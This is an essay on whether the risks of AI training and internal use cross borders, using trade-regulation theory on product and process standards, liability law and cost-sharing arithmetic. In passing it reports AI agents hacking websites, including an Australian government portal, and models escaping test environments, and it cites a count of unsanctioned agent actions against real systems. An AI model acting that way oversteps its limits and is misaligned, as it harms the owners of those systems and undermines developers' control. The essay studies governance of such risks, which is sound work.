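# Do the risks of AI training and internal use cross borders, and does that give importing countries a stake in how AI is made abroad?

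## Why rules on production were expected to stay local

Scholars of trade and regulation distinguish between the pollution from driving a car, which affects the country where it is driven, and the pollution from making it, which affects the country where the factory is. The government of a country that imports cars therefore has a clear reason to care about exhaust but, on the usual account, no reason to care about emissions from foreign car factories.

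Economists and political scientists base much of what they expect of rules in an open economy on this difference. They expect strict exhaust rules to spread from large markets to other countries, because carmakers who want to sell in those markets will build to them, but they expect strict chimney rules to bind only the factories at home. This work is called regulatory competition theory, and it studies what happens to a government's rules once goods, firms and capital can cross its borders.

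A few companies, most of them in the United States or China, build the most capable AI systems, and people in nearly every country use them. Most governments therefore deal with AI as importers. They can set conditions on the service their citizens buy. Whether they also have a stake in how a foreign company builds the system depends on where the harm falls if something goes wrong during development. That harm may spread further than soot does, because a computer in one country can attack a computer in another.

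A product standard is a rule about the qualities of the thing sold, which a buyer or customs officer can in principle check by examining it. A process standard is a rule about how a company makes the thing, whether or not the method leaves a trace in it. Stewart's *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness* (1993) gives limits on pesticide residues in food as an example of a product standard, and limits on what a plant may discharge into a river as an example of a process standard. An externality is a harm to people who neither made nor bought the thing. It is local when it stays inside the country where production takes place, and cross-border when at least part of it falls on people in other countries. The home country is the one whose government has direct authority over the producer (for AI, over the developer and its training). An importing country is one whose people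 and firms use what a foreign producer has made.

### How a strict product rule spreads

The political scientist David Vogel (1995), in *Trading up*, gave the spread of strict rules through trade its best-known name, the California effect. Trading up means that a strict standard in one large market reaches other countries because exporters adopt it. The name goes back to the 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, which authorised California to set tighter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country.

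Scharpf (1997) explains in *The Problem-solving Capacity of Multilevel Governance* that California could keep cars that broke its rules off its own market. The market was large and attractive, so firms in other states built cars to Californian rules in order to sell there. Building to several standards at once is costly, so manufacturers had a reason to lobby for a single national standard, even one stricter than they would have chosen at the outset. Holzinger and Sommerer add in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* that licensing a car is very expensive, so firms want to do it only once.

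In Scharpf's account, this sequence depended on California's legal right to exclude cars that did not meet its rule. That right suspended free trade between the states for this one purpose. Without it, Californians could have bought dirtier, cheaper cars from a neighbouring state, and the rule would have had little force. Buyers' tastes did not drive the sequence, because a cleaner exhaust does almost nothing for the person who pays for it, who still breathes everyone else's fumes. Nor did protection of local industry, since California had no large carmakers of its own.

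He describes a separate route by which strict product rules can spread, which does depend on buyers. Where customers cannot judge quality and have reason to distrust the seller, a strict public rule backed by inspection assures them of quality. Firms under that rule gain customers, and other governments tighten their own rules so that their firms can compete. In his example, the central banks of the main financial centres agreed on common capital requirements in 1988. Countries outside the agreement then raised their own requirements, because their banks would otherwise have been at a disadvantage in borrowing from other banks.

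Neither route is automatic. In *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, Vogel and Kagan restate the thesis of Vogel's book as a claim about what economic integration can do under certain circumstances. The essays they introduce report both stricter standards and continued differences between countries.

### Why a rule on production does not

Process standards largely lack the support of both a right to exclude goods and buyers' interest in quality. *Negative and Positive Integration* (Scharpf 1996) illustrates this with steel. Steel from a furnace with high sulphur dioxide emissions is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive emission controls. The controls raise the price without changing the steel, so a self-interested customer buys the cheaper steel. Under European Community law, the setting of the essay, an importing government could not exclude or tax the dirtier steel, because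 the treaty's health and safety exceptions applied to the product itself, not to how it was made.

His older example is child labour in the United States, which some states wanted to forbid in industry in the early twentieth century. The Supreme Court did not let them prohibit or tax goods children had made in neighbouring states, so a state that banned child labour would only have moved the work across the border. In the end the federal government had to legislate.

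McAusland (2007) models the contrast simply in *Trade, Politics, and the Environment*. A country has a fixed capacity *X* to produce a dirty good. The government caps emissions per unit, *e*, and output is *f*(*e*)*X*, so a tighter cap means less output from the same capacity. The percentage by which output falls when the cap tightens by one per cent is σ. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent, and McAusland assumes it is greater than 1. The owner of a unit of capacity earns the price times *f*(*e*).

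In a country closed to trade, tightening the cap on factory emissions by one per cent cuts output by σ per cent. Scarcity raises the price by σ/ε per cent, so the producer's return falls by σ(ε − 1)/ε per cent and customers bear the rest. If the country is open to trade but too small to move the world price, output falls by the same amount but the price does not change, so the producer's return falls by the full σ per cent. With σ at 0.5 and ε at 2, a cap ten per cent tighter reduces producers' return by about 2.5 per cent in the closed economy and about 5 per cent in the open one. Industry therefore has more reason to fight the rule once trade is free.

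McAusland finds the reverse for pollution that consumers cause. A rule on car exhaust applies to every car sold in the country, including imports, so it doesn't put domestic carmakers at a disadvantage to foreign ones. Domestic carmakers can also sell abroad, where the rule does not apply. Trade can therefore reduce the industry's opposition to exhaust rules while increasing its opposition to rules on factory emissions.

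Governments could escape the pressure by agreeing on a common process standard, but they seldom do. Scharpf explains why by ranking each side's preferences. With product standards, rich and poor countries disagree about how strict the common rule should be, but both would rather have either rule than a fragmented market. With process standards, the poorer countries like no agreement best. A strict common rule would wipe out their less productive industries, which survived on low costs; at the time, an hour of industrial labour cost about a sixth as much in Portugal as in Germany. Even a lax common rule would hurt them, because it would release efficient northern firms from their own strict rules. The rich countries want a strict common rule most and a lax one least. There is therefore no common rule that both groups prefer to having no agreement, so each country keeps its own rules. Stewart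 reaches a similar conclusion more simply. Unlike differences in product rules, differences in process rules don't obstruct trade, so countries lack the shared gain that would draw them towards agreement. He adds that compliance with a common process rule is far harder to monitor.

Holzinger and Sommerer set out the predictions according to what the trade regime permits.

| Trade regime | Product standards | Process standards |
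|---|---|---|
| Countries may block goods on environmental grounds | Race to the top or to the bottom | No race; different standards coexist |
| Countries must accept goods that are lawful in the country of origin | Race to the bottom | Race to the bottom |

The upper row matches the expectation about chimneys. Even where governments may defend their markets, strict rules on production processes do not spread to other countries but coexist with laxer ones.

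The lower row has been a poor forecast. Holzinger and Sommerer followed 17 environmental measures in 24 countries, most of them European, from 1970 to 2005. Eight of the measures were trade-related process standards, six were product standards and three had no direct bearing on trade. Of 918 changes, 865 made the rules stricter. Only 53 made them looser, and 16 of those came from a switch in how laboratories measure car emissions. The count slightly overstates the trend, because it treats every new limit, however lax, as a tightening. One likely reason so few rules were loosened is that most environmental process rules add only marginally to the cost of production, a point Scharpf credits to Vogel, so competition puts little pressure on them. In practice, process rules "exposed to competition" have gone without help from trade, but trade has much less often destroyed them.

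There is also evidence that process rules can spread across borders. Greenhill and co-authors studied collective labour rights, which concern how people work and cannot be seen in the finished product. They found that a country's labour rights depend more on those of its trading partners than on how much it trades. If that is right, conditions in the importing country can affect foreign workplaces, and process rules tend to stay local but do not always do so.

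### Three premises

The argument so far depends on three separate claims: that the harm from production stays in the producing country, that buyers cannot tell from a product how it was made, and that an importing government has no authority over what happens abroad. Not all the sources make the same ones.

McAusland states the claim about local harm most openly. The model assumes that pollution is "purely local", and an earlier working paper with the same main title (McAusland 2003) makes the same assumption in nearly the same words. Scharpf's 1997 essay also considers only problems that local production causes locally, setting aside the ozone layer and air and water pollution that crosses borders. He notes that these cross-border problems would always have needed international action, and that other scholars had already worked out the theory for them.

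Scharpf qualifies his claim about buyers. Some customers do care how a company makes its goods, and he cites the union label on American clothing, the German "blue angel" certificate and the boycott of Shell petrol over the Brent Spar oil installation. Some process rules also affect the design of products. Safety rules for factory workers, for example, shape the machine tools that factories buy, and European governments have harmonised those rules about as readily as product rules. How much of the process buyers can see varies by industry.

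The sources differ most on why a government lacks authority over foreign production. In the 2007 paper, McAusland derives the limit from sovereignty, since a government's jurisdiction ends at its border. The 2003 version derives it from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty behind today's world trade rules. Scharpf points instead to the European treaty's bar on excluding goods because of how they were made. These limits differ in kind, because a government with no power to give orders to a foreign factory may still be free to refuse its goods. The Californian case shows how much refusal can achieve. How far trade law permits refusal based on production method is a legal question with its own history. Writing in 1993, Stewart thought such measures "probably illegal".

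Two of the three claims are enough to explain why process rules fail to spread, namely that buyers cannot see how a product was made and that importing governments have little power over how it is made. This explanation holds even if the pollution crosses borders. The third claim, that harm stays local, supports the judgement that the outcome is acceptable. Stewart explains how most economists reason on this point. Britain's short, fast rivers carry waste away with less damage than the long, slow rivers of Germany or France, so Britain can sensibly allow more discharge. On this view, if each government weighs its own dirty water against its own jobs, standards will and should differ between countries, and foreigners have no grounds for complaint.

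That judgement fails when pollution crosses a border. Stewart recounts that for many years Britain did not control sulphur from its power stations, because most of the damage occurred in Scandinavia and elsewhere. Britain would have paid for cleaner power stations, while other countries got much of the benefit. A government in that position tends to set its standard too low, and the smaller the share of the harm its own people suffer, the lower the standard tends to be. Stewart therefore wants countries to harmonise their rules where the damage crosses borders, but he rejects harmonisation that serves only to even out competition.

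A country's stake is what it would gain if a foreign producer, such as an AI developer, worked more safely. Its leverage is its power to bring that about, usually by setting conditions on access to its market. Norway had a large stake in British power stations because it was downwind of them, but that alone did not give it leverage over them. Similarly, if the harm from AI development crosses borders, importing countries acquire a stake, but all of Scharpf's and McAusland's reasons why process rules do not spread could still hold.

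The original work on regulatory competition treated cross-border harm as a separate case, so evidence of such harm from AI would not refute the theory. It would only move AI development into that case. The dispute is over the factual question of whether the harms from building and handling an advanced AI system stay local, like heavy soot from a chimney, or cross borders, like the emissions from British power stations in the 1980s.

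### The stages before release

The AI equivalent of factory production is training, the process by which a company produces a model, the program at the core of an AI system. Engineers run very large amounts of text, images and computer code through a network of adjustable numbers, and software alters the numbers step by step until the network predicts the material well. In later rounds, they give the model tasks, such as repairing a program, and adjust the numbers to favour whatever led to success. During these rounds the model can often use tools, such as a command line, inside an environment that the engineers intend to keep closed off from the outside.

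The resulting numbers are the model weights. They are stored in a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer. The company saves copies at intervals, so usable weights exist well before training ends. These copies have any dangerous capabilities the model has acquired by then, meaning abilities that could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm, for example through a cyberattack or work with pathogens.

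The developer then tests the model, often while also deploying it internally, which means using it inside the company before or without releasing it to customers. Employees may have the model write the company's own software or run experiments for the next model. The last stage is release, after which customers usually use the model over the internet while the weights stay on machines the developer controls, though some developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

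Under the definitions above, a rule about what the released model may help a customer do is a product standard. Process standards include rules about how securely the company stores the weights, how tightly it confines a model during training, and what tests it runs before its staff use the model. A model that the developer decides not to release goes through every stage except release, so no product standard ever applies to it.

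## The view that AI development is for the home country to regulate

On this view, the United States should decide how American companies train, store and test their models, China should do the same for Chinese companies, and other governments should regulate only the service their people buy. Supporters can accept that development may cause harm and still argue that the home country already has strong reasons to prevent accidents, that existing law deals with most of the harm that reaches other countries, and that foreign governments should not choose how much risk the home country takes.

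### What the home country stands to lose

AI development looks better suited to home control than heavy industry was, because an AI company is harmed by its own failures. A steelmaker loses nothing when sulphur goes up its chimney. If a thief steals an AI company's weights, the company loses control of the model it spent its money making, and the thief can run it without paying. The company's government also loses part of its lead over rival states. If a model misbehaves during training, it does so first on the company's own machines, and the company faces the repairs and the lawsuits.

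The US government has partly acted as this argument predicts. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it federal policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Ten days after President Trump signed it, the government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from two models it had released that week, as Fried recounts in *Who Governs the Machine?*. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, reportedly after the company agreed to stronger safeguards and to give the government access to future models before release. An importing government could have blocked the two models only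 in its own market.

Still, the home country can stand to lose more than any other country and have too little at stake to take precautions that would benefit the world as a whole. Suppose a security measure costs $10 million and would prevent an expected $30 million of harm worldwide. If 60 per cent of that harm would fall on the home country, the measure saves it $18 million and is worth the cost. If the share is 25 per cent, the measure saves it only $7.5 million, and a government that counts only its own people's losses will refuse, even though the world would gain $20 million on balance. Self-interest therefore gives the home country good reason to take cheap precautions at almost any share of the harm, but only weak reason to take expensive ones. For stolen model weights, the share is hard to know in advance because a thief can use the copy against anyone.

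Delay may be the largest drawback of safety measures. A developer that pauses a training run to improve its containment gives rivals time to catch up. A home government that wants to stay ahead will give full weight to that lost time but little to the safety of people abroad.

### The American position in late 2026

The federal government has left most decisions about development to the companies. Under Order 14409's voluntary arrangement, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", a label the National Security Agency assigns for advanced cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order's text does not require this access, although Fried describes it as doing so. It also expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for developing or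 releasing models.

In September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promised internal controls to monitor models during both training and deployment, and to keep models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. The signatories thus accept that AI development needs safeguards, but the accord is voluntary, and Trump has called it "self-policing".

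Trump put this position to foreign leaders on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him as saying that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". SI, short for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, has "robust" in place of "globalist". Opposing "globalist" regulation means rejecting outside authority over American companies, which is the home-country view, while opposing "robust" regulation would also cover strict rules from Washington. Federal policy so far fits both readings. Prokerala notes that the excerpts from the speech did not identify any specific rule he wanted withdrawn.

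Other statements from the autumn show the administration's priorities. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the country in the lead. He said the technology would "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans", according to Hindustan Times in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force's head, Jay Clayton, told an interviewer that "the risk of not being first is high", as STL.News reports in *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). On 20 November Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, Gulf News reports in *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. Elected governments normally put their own citizens first, but foreigners who rely on this one's self-interest to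 protect them are relying on a government that has said it fears losing the race.

Home-country regulation can be stricter than this. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and New York has passed a similar law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that both states ask for quarterly summaries of internal use but have no independent means of checking them. A federal bill that the paper examines would enforce its rules only once a company released a system externally.

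### Harm that arrives with the product

Most people outside the home country encounter a foreign model as customers. If it helps a criminal write malicious software or gives a patient dangerous advice, the harm comes through the service, and the importing government can set conditions on the service or block it. Supporters of home control conclude that importing countries can protect themselves by regulating the service, without regulating how the model is developed.

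The European Union, the largest importer to have legislated, drew much the same line in its AI Act. The two main exclusions, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, are in Article 2. Article 2(6) exempts systems or models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Springlex, 2024). The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says that such activities before release "are not subject to this regulation".

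Lawmakers wrote in the preamble, in the passage artificialintelligenceact.eu reprints as *Recital 25*, that they wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. They did not cite deference to foreign governments, and the exclusions protect a laboratory in Paris as much as one in San Francisco. The Union has therefore adopted the boundary that the home-country view recommends, though not necessarily because it accepts that view.

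The exclusions are also narrower than the Commission's summary suggests. Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, so the Act still applies to it. According to the rest of the recital, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act covers a system used for research unless its makers developed it and put it into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, proposes a way to reconcile these rules, presenting it as one plausible reading of a question that remains open. On this reading, the Act does not cover work on a model before anyone in the company uses it for real tasks. It applies once the company deploys the model internally, unless scientific research is the model's sole purpose.

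A foreign developer has even more difficulty telling whether the Act covers it. The Act applies to developers wherever they are established, but it defines "putting into service" as supply to a user or "for own use in the Union". That definition does not clearly include an American company that uses a model only in its Californian offices. Pistillo suggests the Act could still apply, because it also covers cases where people in the Union use a system's output.

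For models that do go on sale in Europe, Pistillo points to Article 55 and the accompanying code of practice, which require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life, including during development before release. This is a process standard, but supporters of home control can tolerate it because the developer takes on the duty by choosing to sell there.

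According to Pistillo, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public in 2023. Kwon and Casper argue that current rules assume, as ordinary product regulation does, that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from outside use, and that duties start at market entry. Companies often give their staff "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems run code on company servers or start training runs. A model can therefore have the fewest restrictions and the most access to company systems before product rules apply to it.

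### When a model reaches a foreign computer without a sale

When an unreleased model breaks into a foreign computer, some country's law still applies to the break-in. The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* recalls that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. Australia did not need a rule about American training methods to have a legal interest in that intrusion. International law allows a state to apply its own law to conduct abroad that has harmful effects on its territory, within limits that governments still dispute.

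In the classic case, a French steamer, the *Lotus*, struck a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight Turkish sailors on board. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and France objected that only a French court could try him. The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey in 1927. It treated the deaths as if they had occurred on Turkish territory, although the officer had been on the French ship throughout. States later agreed on a different rule for collisions, but the reasoning survived. An American court extended it to business in 1945, when it applied US competition law to a cartel that foreign aluminium producers had formed abroad to restrict supplies to the American market.

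On this basis the victim's country can leave regulation of the laboratory to the home country and still punish the break-in or order compensation. The home country may help. Order 14409 directs federal prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally, including by "employing AI agents". A large developer is also easier to pursue than an anonymous hacker, because its address is known and it often has customers or staff in the victim's country.

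Liability works tolerably well for small and frequent harms, but badly for rare and enormous ones, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion uses methods with a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A court can take at most the whole company, so the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm. If liability were its only motive, it would spend no more than that on prevention.

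Criminal law has a different weakness. Hacking offences generally require intent to gain access, and engineers whose model escaped from a test did not intend that. A victim could still sue for negligence, but would have to show what precautions the company failed to take, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Kwon and Casper observe that outsiders cannot reliably tell which systems a company is running internally or what those systems can do.

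Governments usually intervene before harm occurs when regulating comparable hazards. Kwon and Casper give two American examples. Federal inspectors work on site at nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. In both examples, though, the home government supervises. The weakness of punishment after the event is a reason to supervise AI development in advance, but a supporter of home control can accept that and still insist that the home government do it.

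### Countries that accept different risks

The remaining argument would hold even if foreign regulators were wise and well informed. Stewart extends his argument about British rivers to differences in wealth and taste. Richer societies demand more environmental protection, and even countries of similar wealth value it differently. He quotes a British official who asked why British industry should not profit from Britain's coastline and rivers as Italy profits from its sunshine. A uniform rule would force some countries to give up goods they value more than the extra protection, and might leave others with less protection than they want.

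The equivalent for AI is a country's willingness to run risks for the sake of the industry. The home country receives the salaries, the tax revenue and the military advantage. Its citizens can vote out their own government if it gets the balance wrong, but not a foreign government that sets rules for their laboratories. AI also differs from steel in how it is made. A steelmaker can produce one batch to a foreign customer's specification and the next to its own, but a developer trains a flagship model once and sells it to everyone. If importing countries could each set conditions on that training, the strictest country would in effect decide for all the others.

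The argument assumes that each government's choice reflects what its people want, but Stewart describes how it might not. Suppose there are three levels of protection, with 3 the strictest. Country B wants level 3 if country A is no more than one level below it, and A wants level 2 if it can stay one level below B. Both would be satisfied with A at level 2 and B at level 3. But A does not know what B will choose, guesses level 2, and adopts level 1 to keep its advantage. B then settles for level 2, and both have less protection than they wanted. Stewart doubts that this happens often in environmental policy, because most countries already have standards and cannot easily change them. That reason is weaker for AI development, where governments have far fewer settled rules. If the United States fears losing to China and is unsure how much caution China would accept, its position is similar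 to A's.

Even if a country's rules accurately reflect opinion at home, that opinion can justify only what the country does to itself. British tolerance for acid rain gave Norwegians no reason to accept it. Stewart still opposes letting the injured country impose a standard by itself when harm crosses a border. He considers unilateral bans and taxes on goods from countries with laxer production rules bad for both trade and the environment, and prefers international agreement on partial harmonisation, which the producing country would have to accept.

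## The view that importing countries have a stake in foreign AI development

On this view, if part of the harm from building a model falls abroad, the home government will tolerate too much of it, and every other country would gain from stricter practice there, whether or not it imports the model. Norway similarly had an interest in how Britain ran its power stations, even if Norwegians bought no British electricity, because the stations' emissions contributed to acid rain in Norway.

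The harm could cross borders by three routes, none of which requires the model to be sold. A model in training or internal use could escape its test environment and break into computers in other countries. A thief could copy a model's weights and use the copy against people anywhere. A developer could create a dangerous capability that other companies or criminals soon reproduce, leaving countries that never bought the original model to defend themselves against the imitations.

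### What the home country leaves undone

A low home share, as in the case of the $10 million security measure, can lead a government to refuse a worthwhile precaution. A larger hypothetical example shows what that refusal costs other countries. Suppose a safety measure, such as stricter isolation of its training computers, costs a developer $1 billion a year and reduces the world's expected losses by $4 billion a year, for instance by removing a 1% annual chance of a $400 billion disaster. The developer is based in the home country, so its cost counts as the home country's cost.

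Suppose a measure costs the home country $1 billion and prevents $4 billion in harm. If all the harm would fall at home, the home country gains $3 billion net and has reason to require the measure without prompting from abroad. If only 20 per cent would fall at home, it would spend $1 billion to avoid $0.8 billion in harm, so it does not act, although other countries would have gained $3.2 billion. A country that would bear 5 per cent of the harm therefore has a $0.2 billion stake in the measure.

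Let *H* be the harm a precaution avoids, *C* its cost, and *s* the home country's share of that harm. The home country acts only if *sH* is greater than *C*, but the world as a whole gains whenever *H* is greater than *C*. The home country therefore neglects precautions that cost between *sH* and *H*. If its share is 20 per cent and the harm is $4 billion, it will take any precaution that costs less than $0.8 billion and refuse those that cost between $0.8 billion and $4 billion.

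The formula also limits the argument. If the same $1 billion measure avoided $100 billion of expected harm, a country that bore only 5 per cent of that harm would still avoid $5 billion of expected harm and should act alone. When a home government declines such a precaution, it probably disagrees with other countries about how likely the disaster is rather than who would suffer from it.

So far the example leaves out the developer's own losses in an accident. Suppose the measure also saves the developer *d* a year, on top of the $4 billion it saves everyone else. The home country now gains if *d* + *sH* exceeds *C*. The table shows the home country's net gain in billions of dollars a year.

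| Home share | Developer saves nothing | Developer saves $0.5bn | Developer saves $1.2bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +3.0 | +3.5 | +4.2 |
| 50% | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| 25% | 0 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| 20% | −0.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| 5% | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

In the right-hand column, the developer saves more than it spends, so it should adopt the measure whatever any government wants. In the middle column, the developer would not adopt the measure voluntarily, but its government has reason to require it if the home share is above 12.5 per cent. Importing countries have most to worry about when the developer would lose little from an accident and most of the victims would be foreign.

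The example also assumes that the home country pays the whole cost, but a developer that sells worldwide can pass some of it on through higher prices. If foreign customers pay half, the home country spends $0.5 billion to save $0.8 billion, so it now has reason to act. Importing countries then gain less, because each country's stake is the harm it avoids minus what it loses through higher prices or later access. A country with 5 per cent of the harm and a fifth of the foreign customers would avoid $0.2 billion of losses and pay $0.1 billion. With two-fifths of the customers, it would pay $0.2 billion and gain nothing.

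In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the rules of twenty importing jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. They note that much AI policy in these places aims to secure a fair share of AI's benefits, which many governments consider more pressing than the risks.

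### When two countries build

The United States and China are exposed to each other's accidents. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, distinguish developer states, where companies build large general models, from deployer states, where businesses adapt and use them. They point out that every developer state is also a deployer state. The United States therefore has the same kind of stake in Chinese laboratories that Australia has in American ones.

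Suppose each of the two countries hosts one developer like the one in the example and bears 20 per cent of the harm from either developer, while the rest of the world bears 60 per cent. A country that adopts the measure alone loses $0.2 billion, and the other gains $0.8 billion at no cost. If both adopt it, each pays $1 billion and avoids $1.6 billion of harm, a net gain of $0.6 billion. But each country is $0.2 billion better off not adopting the measure, whatever the other does. So neither adopts it, each misses the $0.6 billion gain, and the rest of the world bears $4.8 billion of harm that the two measures would have prevented.

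Harm that crosses borders, unlike the local pollution that Scharpf and Stewart had in mind, lets countries all gain from an agreement, but each side has to trust the other to keep its word. The article *AI regulation*, which treats digital rule-making as a game between governments, predicts fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, in which a country may accept worse models of its own in return for an advantage over its rivals.

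### Who argues for a foreign stake

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that advanced AI capabilities may create "negative global externalities" and that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make governments reluctant to regulate it adequately. It adds that national regulation may fail to control the risks even inside a country that regulates well, because products and accidents cross borders.

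The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on, makes similar points more cautiously. It says that harm may occur outside the country where a company built or trained the system. It adds that companies have too little reason to invest in safety when third parties bear the harm, and that governments may hold back on safety measures if they think other countries are doing so. The report also describes drawbacks to international coordination, which constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can take years to negotiate. It makes no policy recommendations, so it supports the premise that harm can cross borders without concluding that importing countries should have a say.

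Hacker and colleagues conclude that importing countries have an interest in how foreign developers are regulated. They think these countries can regulate local businesses that build on foreign models, but that local rules cannot remove every risk a general model carries. A technical reason, according to Schwab and colleagues, is that training fixes a model's capabilities and every application built on the model inherits them. For example, the data and safety training a developer chooses determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children, and if it can, people may generate them wherever the model is available.

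Ha-Chi Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) is the fullest account of the legal consequences. It defines cross-border AI harms as those whose effects, scale or chain of causes extend beyond one state. Tran expects these harms to become more frequent and severe, because one underlying model supports applications in many countries and governments differ widely in their ability to supervise them. Governments that put security and economic dominance first may also have an incentive to let the risk fall on others.

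Most of the harm described in this literature comes from products already in use. One of Tran's examples is an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Another is a hypothetical company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model and gives patients wrong advice. In both cases the harm crosses a border through use of the product. The remedies Tran considers, such as insurance and compensation funds, apply mainly after the damage is done.

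*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes a more direct claim about development, that merely creating a model could be hazardous because others may copy, steal or misuse it. The paper describes international governance of AI as a problem "in which all have a stake", though not all countries yet have meaningful representation. It proposes an international body that would certify whether each country's government supervises its AI companies adequately. Member countries would refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, even if nothing was wrong with the goods themselves. This is a process standard, though the paper doesn't call it one.

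They touch on the distinction between product and process standards in one sentence of an appendix, which says that the exceptions in trade law usually cover final products but arguably also "processes and production methods". That sentence may be the closest that published work on AI has come to applying the distinction. Other writers have applied the theory of trading up to AI through the Brussels effect, Anu Bradford's name for the spread of European Union rules to other markets. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes it as the power of ambitious European product standards to raise product standards elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) looks for precedents mainly in European product safety law and data protection. Neither account of the effect separates rules on making a model from rules on selling it. The general argument about foreign harm thus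 has several advocates, but its application to process standards for AI is largely new.

The broadest version of this view gives every country a stake in AI training, wherever it happens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI that far exceeds human abilities, would ban training above set limits. Inspectors would work at permitted training sites, and an international technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying capabilities. The drafters fear that a developer might accidentally and irreversibly cross a dangerous threshold. If they are right, the harm would be so large that even a self-interested home government should want to prevent it. Governments would need the treaty mainly because they are racing one another and disagree about the danger.

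### The precedent of nuclear power

Nuclear electricity is the same however safely the reactor ran, but a reactor accident can harm people in countries that never bought any of the electricity. Governments accepted long ago that this gave them an interest in one another's reactors. Tran describes the two liability systems they created in the 1960s. Under the Paris Convention, a reactor's operator must compensate victims even if it was not at fault. At least €700 million comes first from private insurance, then €500 million from national insurance and €300 million from cover that the member states provide jointly. The Vienna Convention lets each member set its own ceiling on liability.

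Tran describes disputes over nuclear liability that could easily recur with AI. Until the late 1980s the two liability conventions operated separately, so an accident in a country under one did not automatically create liability for damage in a country under the other. Governments also argued over whether a state with few or no reactors should share responsibility for larger and riskier plants elsewhere.

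These conventions entitle people in neighbouring countries to claim compensation, up to a limit. The reactor's home country still licenses it, and neighbouring governments gain no authority over how it runs. The precedent therefore supports a foreign stake in how production is carried out, but home-country advocates can reply that governments can recognise that stake without giving foreigners a say in production.

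### When a country really has a stake

An importing country has a stake only if the harm is real, some of it would fall on that country, and changing how the developer works would reduce it.

On the first point, Tran warns that AI involves what economists call Knightian uncertainty, meaning that no one has a sound basis for assigning probabilities. The calculation above depends heavily on the probability assumed. If the chance of the $400 billion disaster is one in a thousand rather than one in a hundred, the measure avoids only $0.4 billion of harm a year, which is less than it costs, and even a world government would refuse it. The possibility of harm is no longer purely theoretical. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real systems and people during ten test runs, though that count does not establish how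 much damage to expect, or where.

The home country's share of the losses is equally uncertain. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output. If losses followed output, as they might when criminals attack companies, the American share would be close to 25 per cent and the United States would roughly break even on the hypothetical measure. If losses followed population, as in a pandemic, it would avoid about $0.16 billion in losses for the $1 billion it spent. American self-interest may therefore protect foreigners quite well against some harms and poorly against others.

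Harm from foreign AI does not by itself give an importing country a stake in how that AI is made, if the country can stop the harm at its own market. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, argues that for most countries AI's effects will depend on how institutions use it, not on theoretical capabilities in a laboratory. He gives the example of cancer detection systems trained on data from rich countries that misdiagnose patients elsewhere. The fault originates in training abroad, but a health regulator can test the system on local patients and refuse it, so a product standard may be enough.

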